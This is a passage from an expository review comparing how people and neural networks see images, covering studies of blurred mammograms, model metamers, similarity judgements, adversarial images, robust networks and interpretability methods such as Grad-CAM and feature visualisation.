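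They used a low-pass filter, which multiplied the strength of each wave in the image by

exp(−D² / 2D₀²)

where D is the wave's frequency, in cycles per millimetre of breast, and D₀ sets the severity of the blur. A wave with frequency D₀ keeps 61% of its strength, and one with twice that frequency keeps 14%. There were nine levels, from no blur at all to one where D₀ corresponded to a wavelength of 4 millimetres.

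Ten radiologists examined mammograms from 720 examinations, covering 1,440 breasts, 62 of which had cancer. They said whether each breast had a malignant lesion. Each radiologist saw each examination only once, at a randomly chosen level of blur, because remembering a sharper version would have affected the answer. Five networks, trained from different starting weights on sharp mammograms, judged every examination at every level of blur.

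The researchers then needed to separate the effect of the blur from everything else, since some cases are harder than others and some radiologists readier to report cancer. They fitted a statistical model in which the log-odds of the answer "cancer" (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "no cancer") is a sum of four parts:

log-odds = type of lesion + this case + effect of this level of blur on this type + habits of this reader

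The third part measures how much blur lowers an observer's confidence that cancer is present. The researchers also used the model to estimate how well each group's answers separated malignant cases from the rest.

The researchers analysed two types of lesion separately. Microcalcifications are tiny specks of calcium that radiologists often have to zoom in to see. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses, are less localised, so radiologists look at a larger part of the image to judge them. For microcalcifications, blur reduced the confidence and accuracy of both radiologists and networks. Radiologists lost accuracy mainly at the milder levels of blur and networks mainly at the more severe ones, but the researchers could not conclude from this that the two used different features. For soft tissue lesions, blur had almost no effect on the radiologists but clearly reduced the networks' performance.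 If the researchers had combined the two types, they would have wrongly concluded that blur affected radiologists and networks about equally.

The researchers also tested which parts of the image the networks used. Seven radiologists drew boxes around up to three of the most suspicious regions in each image from 120 of the examinations. The researchers then blurred only the inside of the boxes, only the outside, or the whole image, and ran the networks again. With microcalcifications, mild blur inside the boxes did about as much harm as mild blur everywhere, so the networks found the detail that mild blur removes mainly in the regions the radiologists had marked. With severe blur, the area outside the boxes mattered too. With soft tissue lesions, blurring outside the boxes did about as much harm as blurring everything, so the fine detail that affected the networks' answers seems to have been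 scattered over parts of the breast that the radiologists did not find suspicious.

This is some of the best evidence that specialists and networks can use different features for the same diagnosis, but it has weaknesses. Networks trained on sharp images might do badly on blurred ones because blurred images are unfamiliar. The researchers trained other networks on blurred images, and these separated malignant soft tissue lesions from the other cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. The fine detail was therefore unnecessary, and unfamiliarity explains much of the original drop. The radiologists' steady performance also doesn't show which features they normally use. A radiologist who could use either the sharp edge of a mass or its overall brightness would do just as well when the edge disappeared, even if she normally looked at the edge. The reader study also included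 only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions.

The published conclusions are more cautious than those in the 2020 preprint, in which Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues claimed a difference for microcalcifications too and called the networks' fine detail in soft tissue "spurious". Radiologists could do without this detail, but it could still be a genuine sign of disease, so the data did not establish that it was spurious.

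The half-second experiments of Evans and colleagues suggest that radiologists respond to fine texture outside a lesion, even if they do not need it for an ordinary diagnosis. It is still unknown whether the networks rely on the same texture, because neither experiment compared radiologists with networks.

### Images that are the same only to the network

Blurring tests only the kind of information a researcher chooses to remove. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather and colleagues (2023) instead searched for changes that make no difference to a network. Two colours are metamers if they are different mixtures of wavelengths but look identical because they affect the eye's light-sensitive cells in the same way. A model metamer is an image that produces the same numbers as another image at some layer of a network.

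Suppose a picture has three pixels, a, b and c, and a layer calculates a + b and b + c. The pictures (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 4) both produce 3 and 5. Every later layer works only from those two numbers, so the network must give both pictures the same label. VGG16 reduces 150,528 numbers to 4,096, so it can have a vast range of metamers, which are different pictures that produce the same numbers in a layer.

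A computer makes a metamer by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until the numbers at a chosen layer of the network match those for a real photograph. Feather and colleagues asked people which of sixteen kinds of object each metamer showed. People could recognise metamers from early layers but often could not recognise those from late layers at all, although the network still gave them the label of the original photograph. This was true of networks trained with and without labels, and of networks for sound as well as vision.

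Training networks on adversarial images (see the next section) made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but the metamers still did not look like ordinary photographs. Other networks also often failed to recognise a network's metamers. Some of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network and not required by the task.

Metamers are a severe test of output replication, because a person who agreed with a network on every ordinary photograph would still have to say "elephant" when shown something like static. The clerk with her list of weights could do this, but someone who only looked at the picture would have no basis for the answer unless practice taught her to recognise patterns in the static. Such pictures do not appear in a clinic, however, and a person could fail on all of them and still match a network on photographs of real eyes.

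### Judgements of similarity

Researchers also compare people's judgements of how similar pictures are with a network's internal representations. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) mentions three kinds of task for collecting these judgements: people rate pairs of pictures, arrange pictures so that similar ones are close together, or pick the odd one out of three.

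For a network, researchers usually take the numbers that a late layer produces for each picture, called its representation. Suppose the layer gives two numbers, and they are (0.9, 0.1) for a dog, (0.8, 0.3) for a cat and (0.1, 0.9) for a car. A simple measure of similarity is to multiply the matching numbers and add the products:

dog and cat: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75
cat and car: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.35
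dog and car: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

In a set of three such as a dog, a cat and a car, the dog and the cat are the most similar pair, so the car is the odd one out. Researchers repeat this for many sets of three and count how often the network's choice matches people's. Guessing would match a third of the time.

A measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two whole tables of numbers for the same pictures. One table, X, might come from a network and the other, T, from people's judgements:

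CKA = ‖XᵀT‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖TᵀT‖)

Each column of a table is a feature, shifted to have an average of zero. XᵀT multiplies every feature of one table by every feature of the other and adds up the products over the pictures, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared results. If each table has a single feature, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two features. In general, CKA is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern of similarities between pictures, and 0 if no feature in one is correlated with any feature in the other.

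Demircan and colleagues examined whether these representations also predict how people learn. In one experiment, 91 people each saw 120 pictures and chose which of two dinosaurs to deliver each picture to. The dinosaurs liked different things, and what set their tastes apart was how metallic, how food-like or how animal-like a thing was, depending on the group. People had to learn this from feedback. The researchers gave a simple learning formula each of 86 networks' representations of the same pictures, in the same order, and measured how well it predicted people's choices.

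Most of the networks' representations predicted people's choices better than chance, and the best seven were all from versions of CLIP. Larger networks tended to predict the choices better (rank correlation 0.48), as did networks trained on more images (0.52). But the formula could use whichever numbers in the representation helped with the task, and information can be present in a network without affecting the network's own answers, as Glocker and colleagues argued about race in chest X-rays.

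### Are better networks becoming less like people?

Researchers disagree about whether progress in AI is making networks more like human vision. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue that it no longer is. As networks became more accurate, they used to get better at predicting primates' perception and brain activity. According to Linsley and his colleagues, this improvement has stalled, and in some cases reversed, as networks have reached or passed human accuracy. They suspect that the newer networks rely on visual strategies that primates do not use.

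Part of their case comes from an earlier paper by members of the same group, *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022). Fel and colleagues compared the regions of a picture that matter to people with the regions that affected the answers of 84 networks. The more accurate networks tended to match people less well, but networks that the researchers trained to rely on the regions that matter to people became both more accurate and more human-like.

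Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, also added human data to the training, but they used judgements of similarity. People organise things at several levels (a poodle is a dog, a dog is an animal, and an animal is unlike a chair), and the representations of standard networks do not capture all of them. The researchers trained one network to imitate people's judgements, used it to produce artificial judgements about many more pictures, and then adjusted other large networks to fit them. The adjusted networks came closer to people's choices on a range of similarity tasks, including a new set of judgements at different levels, and were more likely to be uncertain where people were. They also performed better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

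Linsley and his colleagues' claim is about what happens when developers pursue accuracy alone, so these findings do not contradict it. Muttenthaler and colleagues would have had less to correct if large networks became human-like without help. The dinosaur experiment is better evidence against the claim, because larger networks trained on more data predicted people's choices more accurately. The 2021 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues also counts against it, but only for five of the seventeen sets of pictures. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* supports the claim, finding that networks trained on richer data agree less with monkeys' brain activity.

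The trend seems to depend on what researchers measure. Networks trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures learn that a fork is metallic and a peach is food, and judgements about categories draw on this kind of knowledge. Tests of which parts of an image matter, or of how brain cells respond, depend more on how an observer arrives at the category, and they give weaker evidence of convergence. Alignment on one measure also does not reliably carry over to another. Demircan and colleagues tested three sets of networks that other researchers had made more human-like, including those of Fel and colleagues, and found no consistent improvement in predicting people's choices.

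Comparisons of how people and networks judge everyday objects, such as forks and peaches, help little in understanding the retinal task. A network could match people's judgements about such objects perfectly and still detect something in an eye that no ophthalmologist had noticed.

### What agreement can establish

Even a clearly positive kappa is weak evidence that two observers use the same features. Suppose that half the images are easy, and both observers always get them right. The other half are dark and blurry, and each observer gets 60% of them right, with errors independent of the other's. Each observer is then right on 80% of all images, and two observers with that accuracy would agree 68% of the time by chance. These two agree on all the easy images and on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the hard ones, which is 76% of all images. Kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, only because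 some images are harder than others.

A kappa near 1 would be much harder to explain in this way, so a person who reached one on a task with two answers would provide good evidence of output replication on the kind of images tested. To show that the person and the network also used the same evidence, researchers would have to change one feature at a time and find that their answers changed together. Even that would not show whether they used the same procedure, as with the two ways of comparing white pixels.

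Low agreement can also be misleading, because it can depend on how researchers choose the images. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or coarsened photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last tiny reduction lowered people's success rate by 0.71 on average, but that of machines by only 0.14. The researchers concluded that people use features that the machines lacked. When others chose the crops by finding where a machine began to fail, however, the machine's success rate dropped more than people's, so the result depended on whose failures were used to select the images.

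These experiments asked people to name objects or find cancers, not to answer as a network would, so people used whatever evidence they normally use. Someone who knew that ResNet-50 tends to follow texture, and who named the elephant skin instead of the cat, might agree with it far more often than the people who scored 0.068 did, at least on pictures where the texture is clear.

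## Can people see the patterns in adversarial images?

A person can imitate ResNet-50's preference for texture because it is easy to put into words. It is harder to imitate a network's response to adversarial images, which have been altered slightly to make the network change its answer. Most people see only the original object, perhaps with some noise. Researchers have tried to find out whether the alterations contain real patterns and whether people can see them.

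### How a slight change can move a score

An adversarial image is an original image x plus a change δ (delta):

altered image = x + δ, where every number in δ lies between −ε and ε

The researcher sets the limit ε (epsilon), which is usually much smaller than the 0–255 range of pixel values (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*). Some researchers limit the total size of the change instead. To find δ, a computer adjusts the pixels in small steps that raise the score for a wrong label. The calculation is much the same as in training, except that training adjusts the weights instead of the pixels.

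A simplified network shows why a slight change can be enough. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The computer raises each number by one level where the weight is positive and lowers it by one level where the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction:

150,528 × 0.01 = 1,505

Raising or lowering each number at random would typically move the score by only √150,528 × 0.01 = 3.9, because most of the effects would cancel. The chosen change is no larger than the random one at any pixel, but it moves the score 388 times as far.

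Real networks may respond to small changes in an image as a simple weighted sum would, even though they are not simple weighted sums overall. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* lists this as one of several possible explanations for adversarial images, along with the shape of the boundaries between a network's classes.

In a well-known example, a network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for a standard image file to store. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), people recognise no meaningful structure in such a change even when it is magnified enough to see. Limited contrast sensitivity is therefore not the only reason people can't recognise these patterns.

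### A network trained on labels that look wrong

These changes might exploit accidents in one network's weights, or they might contain patterns that really do go with the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued for real patterns in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature useful if it is correlated with the correct label, and robust if it stays useful after the worst change that the limit allows. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and a feature that has the value f(x) for image x, the definitions are

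useful: the average of y × f(x) is above zero

robust: the average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) is above zero

Suppose the average of y × f(x) is 0.5 for a feature that responds to ears, and the worst slight change to the images lowers it to 0.4. The feature is robust because the average stays positive. If the average for a faint texture is 0.3 and the worst slight change lowers it to −1.7, the texture is useful but not robust, because an adversary can make it indicate the wrong class.

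Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They took each photograph, say of a dog, picked a class at random, say "cat", and altered the photograph slightly until the network gave it that label.
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although people would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these photographs alone.
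5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

In another version, they replaced the random choice with a fixed rule that turned every dog into a "cat", for example. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes. Guessing would get about 10% right on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the reduced ImageNet.

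| Training photographs | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network trained only on photographs whose labels would look wrong to a person, except where a label in the random version happened to be right. The test photographs were unaltered, so the network could succeed only if the patterns that the computer added to make a dog count as a cat also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks use highly predictive patterns that people do not use.

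Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the random version may be flawed, because the slight changes might also strengthen visible features of the new class a little. Another researcher found that a network can get a small amount of accuracy this way. The fixed rule is a better test, because a network that learned from the visible shapes in that version would call ordinary dogs cats, which would lower its score. The network trained on that version still did far better than guessing.

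However, the experiment did not test people, so it cannot show that they are unable to use these patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns may be small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

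### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to "think like a machine". Across eight experiments, they showed 1,800 people images that networks had labelled strangely and usually asked which label the machine had given. Many of the images were "fooling images", patterns that a computer builds from scratch, rather than by slightly altering a photograph, until a network confidently gives them a label such as "bagel". People chose the network's label over a random one 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance.

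For most of their experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many people did better than chance, rather than how often people agreed with the network. When people had to choose among 48 labels, 88% of them beat chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that guessing produces one match in 48 on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. Half of the people with exactly one match counted too. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded people would have agreed with the network. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead:

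| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling image: network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling image: network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling image: 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Eight images like television static: match one to a label | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digit: nine labels | 16% | 11% |
| Photograph with a small visible patch of noise: two labels | 73% | 50% |
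| Object with an altered surface: two labels | 60% | 50% |

People could therefore tell something about the network's answers in every task, but they were far from replicating them. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the network on even half the images.

Dujmović and colleagues also showed how much people's agreement with the network depends on the alternative labels. A network labelled one image, a bright orange curve, "volcano". Most random alternatives are easy to reject, but a lighter, a missile and a table lamp can also have an orange curve. When people chose among four random labels, they agreed with the network 50% of the time. When all four labels fitted the image's obvious features, agreement fell to 28.5%, and chance was 25%. The researchers picked the competing labels by eye to be hard, which made a fall likely. But the network was over 99% confident in its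 answer with all 1,000 labels available, so it had evidence for a choice that people made only slightly more often than chance when given four labels.

Agreement also depended on which images people saw. Networks were equally confident about two sets of fooling images for the same ten labels. People agreed with the network well above chance on one set, which other viewers had picked as most like the named objects, and below chance on the other, picked as least like them. On static-like images that Dujmović and colleagues made themselves, agreement was at chance overall and not reliably above chance for any single image.

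Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in the altered panda image, and attributed this to the limits of the eye rather than to how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when someone visibly changes an object's colour or pose, which the limits of the eye cannot explain. Each explanation may be right for different images.

In the experiment with static, people did better on later trials, which Zhou and Firestone take as a sign that practice might help. But all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so people could have improved by ruling out images they had already matched, without learning anything new about static.

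### Slight changes that bias people's choices

The patterns in adversarial images can affect people even when they aren't guessing a network's answer. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether slight changes to a picture could influence what 38 people saw in it. They showed each picture, for instance of a cat, for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashing patterns, and asked whether it was a cat or a dog. They designed the changes to mislead ten networks at once, each with a filter in front of it to imitate the eye's blurred vision away from the fovea. For comparison, they also added the changes upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but broke its match with the picture.

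The changes could alter each pixel by 32 levels, enough for people to notice. Veerabadran and colleagues, whose first experiment has the same design, report that people's error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial changes than with the inverted ones. Some of this difference may have arisen because the changes covered useful parts of the picture. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, their error rate was still 13.5% with the adversarial changes and 8.9% with the inverted ones.

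Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with smaller changes and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two nearly identical versions of a picture and chose the one that looked more like another object. For example, the question might be which of two omelette pictures looked more like a cat. The computer had altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards a different label, and people answered questions about both labels. Their answers for the same pair differed depending on the question, so a general preference for the clearer picture could not explain their choices.

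Even when no pixel had changed by more than two levels, people chose slightly more often than chance, 52% of the time, the version that the networks favoured. A network that the researchers had not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. These scores correspond to d′ values, the measure of evidence used earlier for the pixel example, of 0.07 and 1.48. People's efficiency relative to the network was therefore (0.07 / 1.48)², or about 0.2%. Lapses of attention may explain some of the shortfall, but not most of it.

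A large group could have a reliable preference even though each member is nearly guessing. If 1,000 people each had an independent 52% chance of choosing the network's version, the majority would choose it about 90% of the time. An experiment with hundreds of people can therefore show that human vision responds to a pattern even if no individual could use it to replicate the network's answers.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether images had been altered, with limits on the alteration ranging from one to eight levels. Someone could spot the noise in every image without knowing which label it favours, so noticing an alteration is a different ability from identifying that label.

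Veerabadran and colleagues also found that viewers preferred changes made with a vision transformer to those made with a more traditional image network that uses filters. The transformer's changes contained more edges, and people tended to choose the version whose changes had stronger edges. The correlation was weak (0.16), so edges explain only a small part of people's choices.

### Changes made with robust networks

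Researchers can train networks to resist adversarial changes through a method called adversarial training. At each step, the computer alters the training images in the way that most increases the network's error, within the limit, and then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The resulting network, called a robust network, depends less on patterns that slight changes can reverse. It still makes mistakes on altered images, but usually only after larger changes.

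Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that changes made to pictures with robust networks strongly affect how people categorize them. They showed people altered pictures for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal each one showed. At the size of change they focused on, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers altered a picture to make people see a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

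These changes were much larger than those in the omelette experiment. Gaziv and colleagues limited the square root of the sum of the squared changes to 30, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, this is 30 / √150,528 = 0.077 each, or about 20 levels out of 255. Random changes of that size do not stop people from recognising objects, and two typical photographs differ by about 130 on the same measure. But the changes are large enough to add visible parts of another animal, so a person who calls an altered dog a bird may be correctly reporting what the picture now shows.

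The experiment is therefore good evidence that adversarial training makes networks depend more on patterns that people use. It does not show that people can see the patterns ordinary networks depend on. Even with robust networks the match was incomplete, since changes had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a similar robust network.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) found a similar difference between robustified and standard networks in models of human brain activity. It used brain recordings from people looking at ordinary scenes, so it does not show how a brain would respond to the altered pictures.

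*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested robust networks more severely, using an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed. For instance, one network labelled a picture a lion and the other labelled it a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice among the other people matched a person's own choice about 86% of the time.

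The four networks' scores had to average about 50%, because the two networks compared on each picture gave opposite answers and each human choice matched exactly one of them. That average is therefore not evidence that the networks match people poorly, but the scores do show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Seventeen other robust networks, which the researchers had not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust networks therefore use some of the same evidence as people, but they still classify many pictures differently.

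### Artefacts and real regularities

Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, takes seriously the possibility that networks detect features that are useful for prediction but that people cannot make sense of. A feature can be useful without being a real property of the object. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a longer version of the argument, compares some of these features to lens flares, the bright spots that appear in a photograph when light reflects inside the camera. A flare can help someone work out where the sun was, even though the bright spot was not in the scene. Other features may be real regularities that people don't perceive. Buckner argues that scientists need a theory of artefacts for deep networks before they can decide which features to investigate.

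Some adversarial changes involve no predictive pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. The training experiment of Ilyas and colleagues can identify them, because a new network that learns only from such changes should do no better than chance on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues mention another researcher who made changes of this kind and found that a new network could not learn to classify well from them.

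That experiment cannot show whether a pattern is a useful artefact or a real regularity, because a network can learn from either. Agreement among networks does not prove that a pattern is real, since similar networks may produce the same artefact, just as different cameras all produce flares. Buckner notes that rotating an image or removing noise from it defeats some adversarial changes, but this fragility does not prove that the patterns are artefacts, since removing noise could also erase a faint pattern that is really there.

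A better test would vary the object and the equipment separately. In the retinal case, researchers could photograph the same eyes with two cameras and check whether the network's scores depend on the eye or the camera. They could then look for the pattern in measurements made without a network, such as the traced length of the vessels. Korot and colleagues' test at Moorfields changed the patients and the camera together, so it could not separate their effects.

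## Do interpretability methods let people follow a network's processing?

Researchers need some idea of what a pattern is before they can test whether it comes from the eye or the camera. Interpretability methods are supposed to provide this by turning part of a network's arithmetic into something people can look at or read, such as a heat map, an example picture or a named property. A person who understood the result might find the evidence behind the network's answers, which the clerk with her list of weights did not find.

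An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if it makes sense to a person. Suppose a network labels a husky "wolf" because there is snow behind it. "The muzzle looks like a wolf's" would be plausible but unfaithful, while "there is snow" would be faithful, even though snow is a poor reason to call a dog a wolf. But faithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation understandable. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a complete list of a network's parameters would be an entirely faithful explanation, but too complex for anyone to understand.

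### Predicting a model's answers

People can like an explanation without learning anything from it, so researchers also test whether it helps people predict what the model will do. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's answer to a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's answer to it, then predicts the model's answer to an altered version of that input.

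Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 students, using film reviews and records of people's incomes instead of images. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted its answers to the same new inputs again. The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so students could not succeed by working out the right answer.

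Without explanations, the students predicted 63% of the model's answers to reviews and 71% of its answers to income records. Of five kinds of explanation, only LIME clearly helped with the records, raising accuracy by 11 percentage points. LIME makes small changes to one input, measures how the model's answers change, and fits a short weighted sum to those answers. Explanations that compare the input with a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by about 10 points. These were the only two statistically significant improvements in twenty comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The experiment could also have missed real benefits of several points because it was small.

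The students rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions of the model's behavior. So the plausibility of an explanation is a doubtful guide to whether people have learned from it how a model behaves.

Some researchers now use language models instead of people as the predictors because experiments with people are expensive, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). According to the paper's full title, these models can bypass the explanations. Even if a language model did use the explanations, that would not show that a person could.

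### Heat maps show where

A saliency map is a heat map of the image regions that most affected a network's output. There are several ways to make one. A computer can cover each part of the picture in turn and record how far the score drops, or calculate how much a tiny change to each pixel would move the score. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, works with the maps that filters produce in a late layer:

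heat map = Σ wₖAₖ, with negative values set to zero

Aₖ is the map from filter k. The weight wₖ is the average amount by which the score would rise if the numbers in that map rose slightly. Suppose the layer has two filters, with weights 0.5 and −0.2:

```
filter 1     filter 2     heat map
 4   0        0   0        2   0
 0   0        0   3        0   0
```

The top left is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The bottom right is −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which becomes zero. The heat map would be the same whether filter 1 responded to a forked vessel, a dark patch or a trace of the camera, because the calculation uses only the size and position of the response. The map is also coarse. In VGG16, the last layer of filters has 14 by 14 positions for a picture 224 pixels wide, so each cell of the heat map covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels.

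Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of saliency map on 1,150 people, who learned to predict a network's answers in one of three tasks. In one, the network sorted huskies from wolves, mostly by the background. In another it sorted leaves from two plant families, and in the last, photographs of kit foxes and red foxes that it often confused. Each person studied five pictures with the network's answers, predicted its answers to seven new pictures, and did this three times. Some people saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. Averaged over the three tests, people predicted this share of the network's answers:

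| Task | No map | Grad-CAM | Best of the six maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% | 82% |
| Leaves | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 54% | 60% |

The differences in the fox task were not statistically significant. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which visual explanations did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about pictures.

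Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps help when knowing where to look is enough. Once people see that the map highlights the snow, they know the rule. But a map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether their shape, width or colour matters. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes of each task, and the more similar they were, the less the maps helped. With only three tasks, this pattern could have another cause, but it is consistent with the maps showing only where to look.

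Heat maps probably aren't enough to let people follow how a network predicts a person's sex from a retinal photograph. Poplin and colleagues' maps highlighted the optic disc, which gave ophthalmologists a place to look, but men and women both have optic discs, and the maps didn't show what difference between them the network used.

A more faithful map might not be more useful to people. Researchers often test faithfulness by deleting the pixels a map ranks highest and measuring how far the network's score drops. Colin and colleagues found that maps that did better on this test were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful.

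Researchers also compare heat maps with people's markings of what matters in a picture. Colin and colleagues object that this assumes the network relies on the same features as people, which is often untrue. A heat map of a medical image could miss the lesion and still correctly show what the network used, because a network can respond to something outside the lesion, as the networks tested with blurred mammograms seem to have done.

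Heat maps can also make wrong answers convincing. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation on 950 people, mostly with photographs of birds. In one experiment, people saw a photograph with a Grad-CAM map for the network's answer and judged whether the answer was right. They accepted 72% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones.

### Pictures that excite a unit

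Feature visualisation targets a unit, a single part of the network that is usually one filter's map. A computer begins with noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make the unit respond as strongly as possible. For the Sobel filter described earlier, the result would be a patch that is black on the left and white on the right, which gives the maximum response of 1,020 when pixel values range from 0 to 255. The middle column can contain anything because its weights are zero.

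The resulting picture shows an extreme case. The grey patch in the earlier example produced a response of 280 from the same filter, but someone who had seen only the black and white patch might not guess that the filter also responds to such a mild edge. For units deep in a network, adjusting the pixels without constraints tends to produce noise much like an adversarial pattern. Researchers therefore add constraints that favour smoother pictures, so part of what a person sees comes from the constraints rather than the unit.

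In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured what people learn from these pictures. People saw up to nine pictures that strongly excited a unit in GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014, and nine that hardly excited it. They then chose which of two new photographs excited the unit more. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic pictures, and 92% of the time when the examples were ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only for comparison. Without any examples, they did little better than guessing. People who knew about image networks did no better than people who did not.

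These scores are close to the best that people could achieve, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's responses. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, made the task slightly harder by choosing photographs a little way in from the extremes. The stronger one still excited the unit more than about 99 in 100 photographs did. People's accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were ordinary photographs, and nearly to chance when they were synthetic images. They had learned what the unit responds to most, but little about how it responds to other images.

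A person can also pick the right photograph without knowing what in it excites the unit. If all nine examples contain dogs, choosing the new picture with a dog will often work, whether the unit responds to the ears, the fur or the lawn. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict how covering part of a picture would change a unit's response (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*). This test is closer to evidence replication, since the person has to know which part of the picture matters. Feature visualisation improved accuracy only a little, from 60% without any examples to 68% with its synthetic pictures, and simpler kinds of example helped about as much.

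In their 2023 experiments, Zimmermann and colleagues found that none of the newer networks they tested was easier to read than GoogLeNet. Larger networks might have been easier, since they have more units and could give each feature its own. The researchers compared nine networks, with between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and trained on between one million and 400 million pictures, and collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes was easier to read from synthetic pictures than an ordinary ResNet-50, but even for this network, ordinary photographs were more helpful.

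A person who understood single units would still be far from able to follow the network's procedure. GoogLeNet has about 7,000 units. If she judged each unit correctly 92% of the time and her errors were independent, she would get ten in a row right only 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). She would also need to know how the units' responses combine.

### Testing for a named property

Concept-based methods start from a property that people can name. The best-known, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), dates from 2018. To test whether a network's "zebra" score depends on stripes, researchers collect pictures with and without stripes, run them through the network, and record the numbers in one of its layers. They find the direction in those numbers that best separates the striped pictures from the others.

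Suppose the layer has two numbers, a and b, the striped direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the zebra score is 2a + b. One step in the striped direction raises the score by 2 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 2, so the score depends on whatever the direction represents. In a real network the effect varies between pictures, and researchers report the share of zebra pictures for which the step raises the score.

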